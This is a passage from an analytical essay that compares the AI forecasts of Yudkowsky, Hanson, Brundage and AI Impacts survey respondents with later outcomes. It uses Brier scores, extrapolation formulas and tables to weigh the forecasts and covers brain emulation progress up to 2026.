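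Yudkowsky's evidence from the games was about how general the methods were, while Hanson had defined general AI by what one system could do, so to some extent they were arguing about different things. DQN used the same method for every Atari game but trained a separate network for each, and AlphaZero likewise needed separate training for Go, chess and shogi.

A general method could still lead to a general system if somebody automated the work of applying it. Commenters in 2017 suggested a coordinating program that would choose among narrow tools, or train a new one for each new problem, much as DeepMind's engineers did by hand. Brundage's distinction is compatible with that possibility, but it means that beating Lee Sedol was not evidence that anyone had automated this work.

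Transfer between tasks later appeared in language models. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its input, with no retraining. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, later commented on Yudkowsky's post that much of it applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3 as well. He argued that a very simple standard design with a great deal of computing power had beaten many specialised programs, and had then improved substantially just by getting bigger. He was less sure that one project had pulled far ahead, but a year later he judged that GPT-3 had been a year or two ahead of everyone else.

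### Whose predictions were better?

By 2021 Yudkowsky was saying that reality had turned out even further from Hanson's position than his own was. He said that systems had generalised with even simpler designs than he had argued for, and that Hanson had not thought something like GPT-3 should exist. In 2023 a LessWrong contributor reviewed the 700-page record of the debate and concluded that Hanson had done slightly better. The table gives the main verdicts and the objections that others raised or could raise.

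| Question | Better prediction, according to the 2023 review | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Would Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, be a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky (no) | Cyc still has paying customers |
| Could developers transfer learned content between AIs? | Hanson (yes) | Laboratories mostly train new models from scratch |
| Would improvements in method spread between AIs? | Hanson (yes) | The disagreement may have been about AIs that improve themselves |
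| Would better algorithms matter more than more computing power? | Hanson (no) | The extra power was little use until people had algorithms for it |
| Would AI need accumulated human knowledge? | Unclear | One commenter gave this to Hanson outright |
| Would a few big insights be enough? | Unclear | The answer depends on what counts as an insight |

Yudkowsky's worst prediction was about computing power. He had guessed that a mind about as capable as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. From 2012 onwards, the largest training runs used enormously more computation, and performance improved with it. Hanson's remark in *Debating Yudkowsky* about running old methods with more computation on cheaper hardware describes well how deep learning took off. A commenter objected that people in 2008 would have got further with today's research papers than with today's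 chips, but this can't be tested.

Hanson's worst prediction was about Cyc. He called it a promising approach and expected serious AI projects to import its facts, but none of the leading language models needed them. By 2011 he had conceded that Cyc might have too little content, or content in the wrong form. His general point that an AI must know a great deal held up, but he backed the wrong method of supplying that knowledge.

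The reviewer looked for the prediction Yudkowsky claimed to have made, that simple designs would generalise widely, and could not find a clear statement of it. Yudkowsky had said that a human-level AI could learn many different jobs and that few insights were missing, but a machine can rest on few insights and still be complicated, as rockets are. Another reader thought the success of deep learning mostly fell outside the range between the two men's positions and contradicted both. A later comment argued that if people still can't agree on who was right once the results are in, the predictions were probably too vague to count.

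As of December 2026, the most capable general-purpose systems are large neural networks that developers first train to predict text, nearly all of it originally from people. Developers then train them further on human examples and judgments, and with reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check. They also connect the models to tools such as a web browser and a programming environment, and often run many copies as a team. One such model can write software, prove theorems and work for long periods without getting stuck, and it does not need a separately built module for each profession. This fits Yudkowsky's view that a fairly simple design could cover a very wide range of work, and it is close to the evidence that Hanson's sympathetic reader had said would be persuasive. Hanson was closer to right on almost everything else. The models depend on vast amounts of human knowledge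 and computing power, their developers have made thousands of small improvements, and several companies have models of similar strength, with Chinese developers some months behind. AlphaGo Zero was a good guide to how far one learning method could go, but it was misleading about whether AI could do without human knowledge. The takeoff claim remains unsettled, because the models now do a growing share of the research behind their successors, which is the kind of feedback Yudkowsky worried about in 2008.

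## Why did Hanson expect slow progress, and brain emulation first?

Hanson's view of how long general AI would take had a different basis from his case against local takeoff, which was about how widely progress would be shared. In August 2012, more than a year before DeepMind's first Atari paper, he estimated that at current rates general AI was at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries. He still thought so in 2019, after DQN and every version of AlphaGo. He also expected people to learn to copy human brains into computers first.

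### Asking experts about their own subfield

Hanson worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, at Lockheed and then NASA. At a 2012 conference on probability in AI, he was most impressed by a demonstration of a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges rated 26.7% of the sentences true and said 7.9% described an important event in the video. He considered this good work on a very hard problem, and it made him wonder how far the field had come since he left it.

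As Hanson explained in *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that his own subfield had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability in 20 years, without noticeable acceleration. A few others at the conference who had been in the field that long roughly agreed. If a subfield covers a fraction *f* of the distance in 20 years and continues at the same pace, the number of years still to go is

$$\frac{20}{f} - 20$$

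A rate of 5% gives 400 − 20 = 380 years, and 10% gives 200 − 20 = 180 years. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimated that half of AI's subfields would take two to four centuries to reach human level. He added that general AI probably needs human-level ability in most subfields, so it would take even longer.

Until 2017, Hanson kept asking the question of experts he met at conferences and talks. The table combines his notes with the list in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), and the fourth column is calculated with the formula above.

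| Subfield | Expert, year | Distance covered in 20 years | Years still to go | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 380 | None |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | 180 | None |
| Computer-assisted training | Wendy Hall, 2013 | under 1% | over 1,980 | Not given |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 80 | Not given |
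| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | Already past human level | 0 | Not given |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | under 1% | over 1,980 | Faster |
| Early human vision | Timothy Meese, 2014 | 5% | 380 | Slower |
| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi, 2015 | 10% | 180 | Slower |
| Big data analysis | David Kelley, 2015 | 5% | 380 | Faster in the last 2–3 years |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | 180 | Faster in the last 5 years |
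| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | 380 | Faster in the last 5 years |
| Explanations people can follow | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | under 0.5% | over 3,980 | Not given |

Hanson's sample was small and made up of people he happened to meet, none of whom represented reinforcement learning or game-playing. He asked about each subfield as researchers had defined it 20 years earlier, to avoid picking out areas in hindsight because they had turned out well. That was a sensible precaution, but it makes the survey slow to reflect a new method that spans several of the old subfields.

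The last column is more interesting than Hanson's summary suggests. Kelley, Kautz and Legault, the only experts to comment on the pace of progress after January 2015, all said that it had recently increased. With only three answers, their agreement could easily be chance, but it is also what we would expect if deep learning had begun to speed up several subfields at once.

### If the pace changes

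The estimate depends heavily on a constant pace. Suppose instead that the rate of progress is multiplied by *g* every 20 years. The number of years still to go is then

$$20\,\log_g\!\left(1 + \frac{g-1}{f}\right) - 20$$

| Pace of progress | 5% covered so far | 10% covered so far | 20% covered so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 380 years | 180 years | 80 years |
| Half as fast again every 20 years | 98 | 68 | 42 |
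| Doubles every 20 years | 68 | 49 | 32 |
| Quadruples every 20 years | 39 | 30 | 20 |

The top row also shows how misjudging the distance affects the estimate. An expert who says 5% when the right answer is 10% adds 200 years, and few people could defend choosing one number over the other.

AI Impacts asked researchers a similar question in its 2016 survey, and their answers implied a median of 36 years from 2020, compared with 372 for Hanson's sample. Hanson suggested the gap arose because he had asked only people with at least 20 years in their field. According to AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI), the answers from the eight people with that much experience in the 2016 survey implied 142 years, so experience explains part of the gap. Newcomers may have overrated recent work or seen only the faster years.

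Carl Shulman and Mark Xu, two AI-risk researchers, later objected that the constant-pace estimate leads to an absurd result. The computing power available to AI researchers had grown about a thousandfold over the 20 years that Hanson's experts were assessing. If computing prices kept falling and the world economy kept growing at their historical rates for 372 years, the largest training run could use about 10⁵³ times more computation than in 2020. That amount would far exceed their estimate of the computation evolution needed to produce human brains.

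They compared the experts to someone who starts with one dollar and whose savings grow by 10% a year. Reaching $1 billion takes 217 years, but reaching $10 billion takes only 24 more. If the saver reached $1 billion and assumed that the first tenth of the goal had taken a tenth of the time, they would expect to need more than 2,000 years in total. Similarly, if the resources behind AI grow exponentially, the last 90% of the progress might take much less than nine times as long as the first 10%.

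Hanson could not easily reply that computing power isn't what holds AI back, because he had argued that better algorithms come largely from better hardware. But he also expected hardware to improve more slowly in the coming decades, in which case the 372 years would bring much less than a 10⁵³-fold increase. The objection is a good reason to doubt that an expert's "5%" can be extended in a straight line, though it does not prove that general AI is near.

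### Why not just ask for a date?

Researchers asked directly when general AI would arrive usually said in 40 or 50 years. Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that he trusted these answers less than researchers' judgements about problems they had worked on themselves, because people are inconsistent when they think about distant, abstract things. The researchers expected machines to be able to do almost everything much sooner than they expected most people to lose their jobs, although the job losses should follow once machines are cheaper than people. He argued that someone who has spent 20 years on a particular problem remembers all the obstacles that nobody has overcome.

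This is a fair reason to prefer questions about the past, but it doesn't show that the experts answered on a scale that can be extrapolated. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* offers several explanations of the mismatch. For instance, researchers may expect the fraction covered to grow exponentially without calling that "acceleration", or they may expect a few fast-moving subfields to produce general AI without the rest.

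Hanson also used the estimate to argue that general AI was unlikely to arrive unexpectedly soon. If it might come from one unpredictable discovery, and the average wait is 200 years, there is a half-percent chance of it every year. But if it requires a long accumulation of modest advances, and researchers are nowhere near halfway, the chance in the next five years is much smaller. His argument therefore depends on his view that progress comes in many small steps, because without it even a correct average of two centuries gives only limited reassurance about the near term.

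### One game among many subfields

AlphaGo hardly affected Hanson's date because he was estimating when half of the subfields would reach human level. That date depends on the median subfield, and the median does not move when one subfield advances far ahead of the rest. Suppose there are 41 subfields and each has covered 5% of the distance. If one jumps to 100%, the mean rises to about 7.3%, but the median stays at 5%. Hanson's list included constraint satisfaction, where computers had passed people two decades earlier, and the overall estimate was still in centuries.

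The argument fails if the method behind the Go win also speeds up progress in the other subfields, because the old average rate would then be out of date. By 2014 Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, had told Hanson that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in 20 years, although deeper question answering still had far to go. Anyone who thought AlphaGo's networks were part of the same development had a reason to revise the estimate, even though the Go result was only one data point.

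### Copying a brain without understanding it

Hanson's expectation that emulation would come first has a simple logic. Old software can run on a new computer if somebody writes a program that imitates the old machine, and that person need not understand how the software works. A brain emulation, which Hanson calls an "em", would treat the brain in the same way. It needs three things:

1. a scan of one person's brain, detailed enough to show the cells and their connections;
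2. models of how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones;
3. a computer powerful enough to run all the cell models together.

Brain emulation doesn't require a theory of intelligence. Its progress depends on microscopes, cell biology and the price of computing, so a program that plays Go is almost no evidence about when it will be ready. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expected brain emulations, or "ems", within perhaps a century, when ordinary AI would still be less than halfway to human-level ability. "The em revolution won't happen soon", he told an interviewer for MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), but he thought it might take only five years once it began.

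The best-known technical study of emulation is a 2008 report by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*. They did not know how much detail a successful emulation would need, so they estimated the computing power each level would require and projected when a million-dollar machine would provide it.

| What the emulation represents | Operations per second | Projected year |
|---|---|---|
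| Neurons as simple units that fire or stay silent | 10¹⁸ | 2019 |
| Electrical activity in the parts of each neuron | 10²² | 2033 |
| Chemical concentrations as well | 10²⁵ | 2044 |

The first date was too early, because no supercomputer officially passed 10¹⁸ operations per second until 2022, and the one that did cost about $600 million. The 25-year spread in the table also comes from uncertainty about biology, which faster chips cannot remove.

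The roadmap appeared five years before DQN, so it can't be read as dismissing DQN's results on games. Sandberg's 2014 forecast combined guesses about computing, scanning and neuroscience, and put the middle of the range around 2060, if emulation ever arrives. It did not use game-playing programs as an input, but that doesn't show that he thought they were unimportant for ordinary AI. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought emulation would not succeed within the next fifteen years or so, because several of the technologies it needs were visibly missing. He thought it was conceivable, though unlikely, that somebody would soon find the right insight for ordinary AI. So one could agree with Hanson about how emulation works and still worry about a sudden breakthrough in ordinary AI.

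Other emulation work of the period had little to do with this question. In 2015 Henry Markram and colleagues simulated about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex, using measurements from many animals to fill in what they had not observed. The simulation tested cell models and computing, and did not depend on any view of deep reinforcement learning's results on Atari games.

### Two objections from readers

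Hanson said the most common complaint from people who found his book too tame was that ordinary AI would arrive within hours of the first ems. They argued that if the best AI researchers were copied a million times and each copy ran a million times faster than a person, progress might become a hundred billion times faster, and three centuries of work would take about a tenth of a second.

Hanson's first answer was that a million ems at a million times human speed would cost at least as much as a trillion at ordinary speed, so the em economy would have to grow enormously before anybody could pay for them. He also cited evidence that research progress grows roughly with the square root of the number of researchers. But the square root of a hundred billion is about 316,000, and three centuries divided by that is still only about eight hours. Diminishing returns on this scale would not have been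 enough to defend his book's premise, so his answer depends mainly on cost.

Hanson preferred to measure time in doublings of the economy, which take about 15 years each, so three centuries contain 20. If brain emulations (ems) arrived halfway, ten doublings would remain, and an em economy that doubled every month would complete them in ten months. He expected ems to think so fast that they would live through at least ten centuries in those ten months.

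J. Storrs Hall, who had written a book on AI, objected to the premise that ems would come first. He was commenting on a passage posted by Muehlhauser (2016) in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, in which Hanson argues against local takeoff. Hall agreed with Hanson about takeoff, but called it "very shaky" to think that AI was unlikely in the coming century while emulation was likely. He expected AI to develop as aviation had. Few people invested in aircraft until they saw that aircraft worked, and then money and talent arrived quickly, which brought better results and more money. He thought this was starting to happen in AI. If he was right, the 20 years of slow progress that experts reported took place in a poorly funded field that was about to become well funded, so their average was a bad guide to future progress.

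### Large pipes and small ones

In *This AI Boom Will Also Bust*, published in December, Hanson (2016) used an analogy with pipes to explain his economic reason for doubting the deep-learning boom. An invention that made every kind of pipe cheaper could be worth as much as everything people spend on pipes. An invention that worked only for the very largest pipes would make for spectacular demonstrations, but its total benefit would be limited because most of the value of pipes lies in small ones.

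Hanson thought deep learning was like an improvement to large pipes, useful only in a few places, because it needed a great deal of data and skilled staff while most firms had small prediction problems. A computer scientist had told him that most firms that thought they wanted advanced machine learning only needed linear regression on cleaned-up data. When he repeated this on Twitter, almost all the people who saw such projects from the inside agreed. Some firms were losing money by using fashionable methods where simple ones would do.

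His target was the idea that deep learning would remake the economy within two decades. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, two Oxford researchers, had estimated that 47% of US jobs were at risk from computers, perhaps within a decade or two. Hanson set out what people should see if a change of that size had begun:

- **Revenue.** The prediction industry should be growing towards a substantial share of world income, with new applications succeeding at an astonishing rate in many fields.
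- **Stock prices.** Investors who foresaw this should already have pushed up the value of the companies involved far more than they had.
- **Jobs.** Even if self-driving vehicles replaced most drivers within a few decades, that would be within the historical range. To go clearly beyond it, automation would have to displace ten more occupations of that size in the same period.

He saw none of this in 2016, and concluded that to the extent that the boom rested on such hopes, it "must soon bust".

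On LessWrong, one reader agreed with Hanson's account after spending a summer on neural networks, mostly trying to get good training data. The reader found that with good data, the team's previous method would have worked just as well, and faster. A second commenter described a cycle in which a new trick solves one problem, enthusiasts promise too much, funding disappears, and a few people carry on until the next trick. A third asked whether the boom would bust at all, or give way to more general designs that needed less data and supervision. This was the best of the three comments, because Hanson's analogy assumed that each firm would have to build its own large pipe.

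Hanson later checked the claim about jobs himself, working with the researcher Keller Scholl and using 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 kinds of US job were between 1999 and 2019. He explained in *Automation*, an earlier post about the study, that most revolutions grow out of trends that can be measured beforehand. Hanson (2020) reported in *No Recent Automation Revolution* that neither the amount of automation nor the kinds of job affected had changed from the old pattern, and that an increase in automation did not predict lower pay or fewer jobs. The study is good evidence against a revolution before 2020, though it could not detect one based on technology still in the laboratory.

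### The tests in 2026

Ten years later, the boom has not ended in a bust. OpenAI, which had nothing to sell in 2016, had annualized revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to the Fortune article *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*. Another Fortune article, *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, reported that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned combined capital spending of up to about $740 billion for the year, much of it for AI. Stock prices also now meet the test that they did not meet in 2016. The Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* put the value of Anthropic, which did not exist when Hanson wrote, at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading.

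The revenue test is less clear. World output is around $120 trillion a year, so OpenAI's revenue is about 0.04% of it. Even with its competitors' revenue added, the share would not be a "substantial fraction" of the world economy. But language models are used in a very wide range of work, which he said would happen in the early stages of a true revolution. The technology now also reaches small-scale uses, the "small pipes" in his analogy, because a small firm can pay a little to use a model that somebody else has trained instead of gathering data and training its own.

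Employment data still support Hanson's expectation of slow progress. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 US layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is little more than a tenth of a percent of American jobs, spread over three and a half years. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or not mention it when it was the reason. Frey and Osborne's two decades run until 2033, but automation would have to speed up enormously to reach close to half of all jobs by then.

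A crash could still come. *European Central Bank Warns That AI Crash Is Looming* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that economists and financial researchers at the bank warned of one in August 2026. But a crash now would do little to vindicate the 2016 essay, because it would come too late to count as "soon" and because investors can lose money on a technology that goes on to change the economy, as they did with railways.

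### Maps of brains

Emulation has advanced much more slowly than ordinary AI. The table shows how far researchers have got in mapping the wiring of four kinds of brain.

| Animal | Neurons in the whole nervous system or brain | Best map |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete, 1986 |
| Fruit fly | about 139,000 | Complete adult brain, October 2024 |
| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, April 2025 |
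| Human | about 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex, May 2024 |

The human sample is about a millionth of a brain, and its images take up 1.4 million gigabytes, so a whole brain at that resolution would need more than a million times as much storage. Even a complete map is not an emulation, because it leaves out much of what determines how strongly one cell affects another. Nobody has produced a convincing emulation of the roundworm, whose wiring has been known for 40 years. Hanson was right that emulation requires no theory of intelligence, but it does require a theory of cells, and that has been a serious obstacle.

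There has been some progress on that part too. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fly's wiring diagram into a simulation in which every neuron follows the same simple rule. The simulation correctly predicted which neurons control parts of feeding and grooming. In November 2025 a team from the Allen Institute and Japan simulated an entire mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons, on the supercomputer Fugaku. They built it from general data about mouse brains, so it was not a copy of any particular mouse's cortex.

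The two routes also turned out to be less separate than Hanson's argument implies. Researchers could map the fly's brain largely because deep networks traced its neurons through millions of images, with people correcting the mistakes. In another 2024 study, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues used deep-learning methods to estimate unknown properties of neurons in the fly's visual system. Advances in deep learning are therefore some evidence about when emulation will arrive, though the game results themselves add little to that evidence.

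Hanson's ordering now looks wrong. He expected ordinary AI to be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived, but language models can already do a skilled programmer's work for a day or more, while emulation has only reached parts of a fly. The subfield estimate also looks wrong. At the pace Cardie reported in 2013, language processing would not have reached human level until about 2093. One reader of Hanson's argument about the length of the em era later commented that it was "past time to declare that this post has aged badly".

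Hanson has not clearly withdrawn the estimate. In a 2026 post against blocking AI, he treated advanced AIs as humanity's descendants and acknowledged a risk that they would kill their ancestors, but wrote "that's hardly something to expect". A reader remarked that this was the second recent post in which he seemed to have changed his mind about general AI being decades or centuries away, and asked him to explain. Hanson replied, "I said nothing about timescales here."

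## What did people forecast at the time, and how did it turn out?

Nobody can check Hanson's estimate of centuries yet, but in 2016 and 2017 several people made forecasts with a date and a probability attached. A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here n is the number of forecasts, p is the probability someone gave to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and a person who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

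### The odds on Lee Sedol

On 8 March 2016, the day before the first game, users of the forecasting site Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of beating Lee Sedol, and users of Metaculus gave it 64%. Both figures had changed little since early February.

In the 2021 discussions of takeoff speed, Yudkowsky remembered much lower odds. He said that superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on such questions, had given AlphaGo a 20% chance. He had not disagreed, and he lost money betting the same way. A commenter cited the figures from the two sites and called his statement false. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant superforecasters, whereas anyone could forecast on those sites. He was surprised that his memory could be so wrong, since he had bet his own money and advised others to do the same.

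Both accounts could be true. The commenter found that a fair number of Metaculus users had put AlphaGo's chance of winning at 20%, although more than 80% of users had put it higher. AlphaGo won, so a forecast of 65% has a Brier score of 0.12 and a forecast of 20% scores 0.64. The difference is large, but this was a single match, and events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. Yudkowsky's lost bet is harder to grade because his confidence has to be judged from the odds he accepted, which he did not give in that exchange.

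The disagreement matters because Yudkowsky was using AlphaGo as a case where people who expected smooth progress had been surprised. If most forecasters thought AlphaGo was the favourite by February, the win in March cannot have surprised them much. Another commenter replied that the surprise had come in January, when DeepMind announced the victory over Fan Hui. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives this some support, since it said in 2014 that Go programs might beat the world champion in about a decade if they kept improving at their recent rate. Metaculus users also seem to have been surprised by the announcement, but their question concerned only 2016. A person could have thought a win unlikely that year and still have expected one soon afterwards.

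### Brundage's Atari curves

In April 2016 Brundage plotted the best mean and median Atari scores to date and extended each series with a straight line and an exponential curve. In May he used the median graph to forecast a score of 190–250% on the human scale by the end of the year, but he gave no figure for the mean. When he checked the forecast in early 2017, two new DeepMind papers had reported medians, one near the bottom of his range and one near the top, and he judged the forecast about right.

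In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) later put the best median score of 2016 at about 150% for a program that used the same settings in every game, and about 250% for one whose settings researchers had tuned for each game. He had by then made clear that his 2016 forecast was about the first kind of program, and by that standard it was too high.

He gave a confidence level for each of his forecasts for 2017, so they can be properly scored. The last column gives the squared error for each forecast, and the Brier score is the average of that column.

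| Forecast for 2017 | Confidence | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best median Atari score of 300–500% | 80% | True (434%) | 0.04 |
| Best median Atari score of 400–500% | 60% | True (434%) | 0.16 |
| Best mean Atari score of 1,500–4,000% | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| A program matches A3C's Atari score with 5% of the data | 70% | True | 0.09 |
| A program scores over 120% at Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | False | 0.49 |
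| Scores over 120% in Labyrinth, a set of 3D tasks | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| No human beats a program like AlphaGo over five games | 90% | True | 0.01 |
| One of the top three programs in a StarCraft contest uses deep learning | 60% | False (fourth place) | 0.36 |
| A really impressive result in transfer learning | 70% | False | 0.49 |
| Speech recognition essentially solved | 60% | False | 0.36 |
| No human-level AI | 95% | True | 0.00 |

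The average is 0.21. Brundage reported 0.22 because his sum included a twelfth forecast that he had said he would leave out. He described the result as "better than chance, but barely".

This is too harsh, because even exactly right probabilities score poorly when they are close to 50%. If an event's true probability is p and a forecaster gives it p, the expected squared error is p(1 − p). For a 60% forecast that is 0.24, nearly as bad as the 0.25 for a coin toss. Brundage's Brier score on these eleven questions was 0.21, and a forecaster whose confidence levels were all exactly right would have expected 0.19. His levels also implied that between seven and eight of the forecasts would come true, and seven did. Most of his score therefore reflects justified uncertainty.

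Hardware is a more serious problem. The median of 434% came from Ape-X, a DeepMind system in which many copies of the program played at once and sent their most useful experiences to a central learner. Marc Bellemare, who had led the work on exploration bonuses, helped Brundage grade the Atari forecasts and warned him about the difference in hardware. Bellemare thought none of the three forecasts about average scores would have come true with the computing power that earlier programs used. Among programs with resources like those of 2016, the best median Brundage knew of was Rainbow's 223%. If those three forecasts count as false, his overall score rises from 0.21 to 0.30, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

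Brundage had argued in March 2016 that people should compare AlphaGo only with programs that had similar resources, but he didn't specify how much hardware his own Atari forecasts allowed. This makes the forecasts hard to use in the argument over the route claim. He correctly predicted what a rich laboratory would achieve, but he did so by extending a trend from programs that ran on less hardware.

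Brundage narrowly missed on Montezuma's Revenge. A single run of Bellemare's program passed 120% in 2016, but other runs did not repeat it, and Brundage declined to count it. Random network distillation passed that level on average in October 2018, ten months after his deadline. He also gave a 50% chance that a program would beat a professional at StarCraft by the end of 2018, and he made a bet on this with another forecaster. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals in December 2018.

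Brundage concluded that his forecasts were most accurate where he could extrapolate from a series of numbers, and least accurate where he had relied on a few enthusiastic experts or on a subject being fashionable. Transfer learning was one of the fashionable subjects. His forecast about it also had the most bearing on general AI, since he had said in 2016 that the game-playing methods lacked transfer.

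### Three questions for machine-learning researchers

Brundage was one person who followed Atari closely, whereas AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) collected the views of 352 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Grace and John Salvatier ran the survey with three collaborators. They asked respondents for their "current best guesses" and estimated that the survey would take 12 minutes, according to the introduction reproduced in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*.

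Each researcher who reached the part on narrow tasks saw four of them, picked at random from a list of 32. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could carry it out in less than a year if it chose to. Half the researchers said how many years it would take for the chance that a task was feasible to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated that chance within 10, 20 and 50 years. The table gives the median answers for the three tasks that bear directly on the sceptical arguments about games.

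| Task | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10, 20 and 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games, with no game-specific knowledge | 5, 10, 15 | 50%, 60%, 92.5% |
| Beat human novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of play, with no game-specific knowledge | 2, 5, 10 | 40%, 75%, 95% |
| Beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played | 3.5, 8.5, 19.5 | 10%, 25%, 60% |

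Each median is based on only a few answers. The first task had 19 answers to one wording and 20 to the other. If all 352 researchers had answered four tasks each, the average would have been 22 answers per wording, so the medians for the other two tasks are probably based on a similar number.

The two wordings also produced contradictory forecasts. One group of researchers was asked when AI would have an even chance of achieving the Go task, and the median answer was in eight and a half years. The other group was asked how likely this was within ten years, and the median answer was 10%. Random differences between two groups of about twenty could explain part of this, but AI Impacts found throughout the survey that people gave later forecasts when asked for a probability by a fixed date.

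For the 20-minute Atari task, one group gave a 90% chance of success within ten years and the other gave 40%. If a laboratory could do the task by 2026, the first group's squared error is 0.01 and the second's is 0.36. If not, the errors are 0.81 and 0.16. A reader could use the survey to show that researchers were too optimistic or too cautious, depending on which half of the sample they quoted.

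The two-hour Atari results come close to that task but don't settle whether it was achieved. In 2021 EfficientZero matched or beat the professional tester at at least half of its 26 games, which is a higher standard than beating novices. But it had nearly six times as much practice as the question allowed. Given this, the five-year median forecast was reasonable, though perhaps slightly early.

AlphaGo Zero's success in 2017 does not count for the Go task, because it played far more games than any professional. The question limits the number of games but not the amount of computation, so a program could meet it by searching very deeply in each game or by practising on imagined games. Such a win would satisfy the wording without showing whether the program learned from experience as efficiently as a person does.

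### Did Agent57 settle the first one?

DeepMind announced Agent57's success at all 57 benchmark games in March 2020. Grace asked the next day whether this met the survey's wording, and broke the question into four parts:

1. **Did it beat professional testers?** Probably. For 49 of the games the baseline came from DeepMind's professional tester, and she assumed that the others met a similar standard. She noted that the testers were not top players, since higher scores were easy to find online.
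2. **Did it use game-specific knowledge?** As far as she could tell, it did not, though she wanted to hear from people who knew the technical details better.
3. **Did it play all Atari games?** No, because there are hundreds. But most of the 57 were a random sample, so a method that worked on all of them should work on the rest. Researchers had spent eight years developing methods on these particular games, which might have made the methods fit them unusually well. She doubted that closing such a gap would take a good laboratory more than another year, which is all that "feasible" required.
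4. **Was anything else wrong with the result?** She knew of nothing, but suggested waiting a few weeks.

She concluded that the task was "more likely than not" feasible. Her reasoning is sound. The third step matters most, because without the random sample, 57 successes would be much weaker evidence about the other games. But the question set no limit on practice, so the result does not affect the complaint that such programs learn slowly.

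The median researcher had given this a 10% chance of happening by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026. Even perfectly calibrated forecasts would produce some apparent misses like this one, since about three of the 32 tasks on the list should arrive by their 10% date. Grace advised waiting for more results before reading much into this one.

Some of those results have come in, and they are mixed. The median researcher gave AI an even chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics contest for university students, within 35 years, and the other group gave it a 5% chance within ten. In November 2025 DeepSeek's proof-writing system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human had scored 90. Researchers also gave an even chance that within five and a half years a robot could fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee. But in October 2022, after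 that period had ended, Yahav Avigal and colleagues reported a robot record of 30 to 40 garments an hour, far slower than a person.

The early successes are a poor basis for correcting the same researchers' forecasts of general AI, because the corrected date depends on which question and which result are used. The researchers gave an even chance that within 40 years machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The Atari task took about four years instead of ten, and shortening 40 years in the same proportion gives 16, or about 2032. But when the survey question was about automating every occupation, which should be no harder than automating every task, the median answer was 90 years. The same correction then gives 36 years, or about 2052. Scaling by the laundry result would lengthen the forecasts instead. Atari and the Putnam also have clear scores and are easy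 to practise many times, which, as the sceptics repeatedly pointed out, is not true of most work.

### Hanson's bet on common sense

Hanson made a broader forecast in the summer of 2016, in a review of Calum Chace's book *The Economic Singularity*. Chace quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, as expecting machines to show common sense within a decade. Hanson offered to bet $5,000 against $100 that there would be no "full human level common sense AI" by then.

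Chace accepted, and the deadline was 23 July 2026. Chace explained in *common-sense, Einstein* that the two men did not try to define common sense. They appointed David Wood, who chaired the discussion group London Futurists, as an impartial judge. Wood does not appear to have published a verdict.

The odds give an unusually precise measure of Hanson's scepticism. A person who risks $5,000 to win $100 can expect to profit only if the chance of losing is below

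$$\frac{100}{5{,}000 + 100} \approx 2\%$$

Chace's side of the bet is much weaker evidence of his own view, because he could have found the offer attractive even if he thought Hinton was probably wrong.

Who should win depends on the wording. Chace described common sense as a mental model of the world for predicting the results of an action. In his example, which came from the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, people know that if a chair were thrown from a stage into an audience, the audience would put up their hands, and some damage and upset would follow. Language models could answer questions like this well before July 2026, so by that description Chace has the better claim. Hanson's phrase "full human level" is a stricter standard, as one of his readers pointed out at the time. A machine might meet Chace's description and still make mistakes in everyday situations that hardly any adult would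 make.

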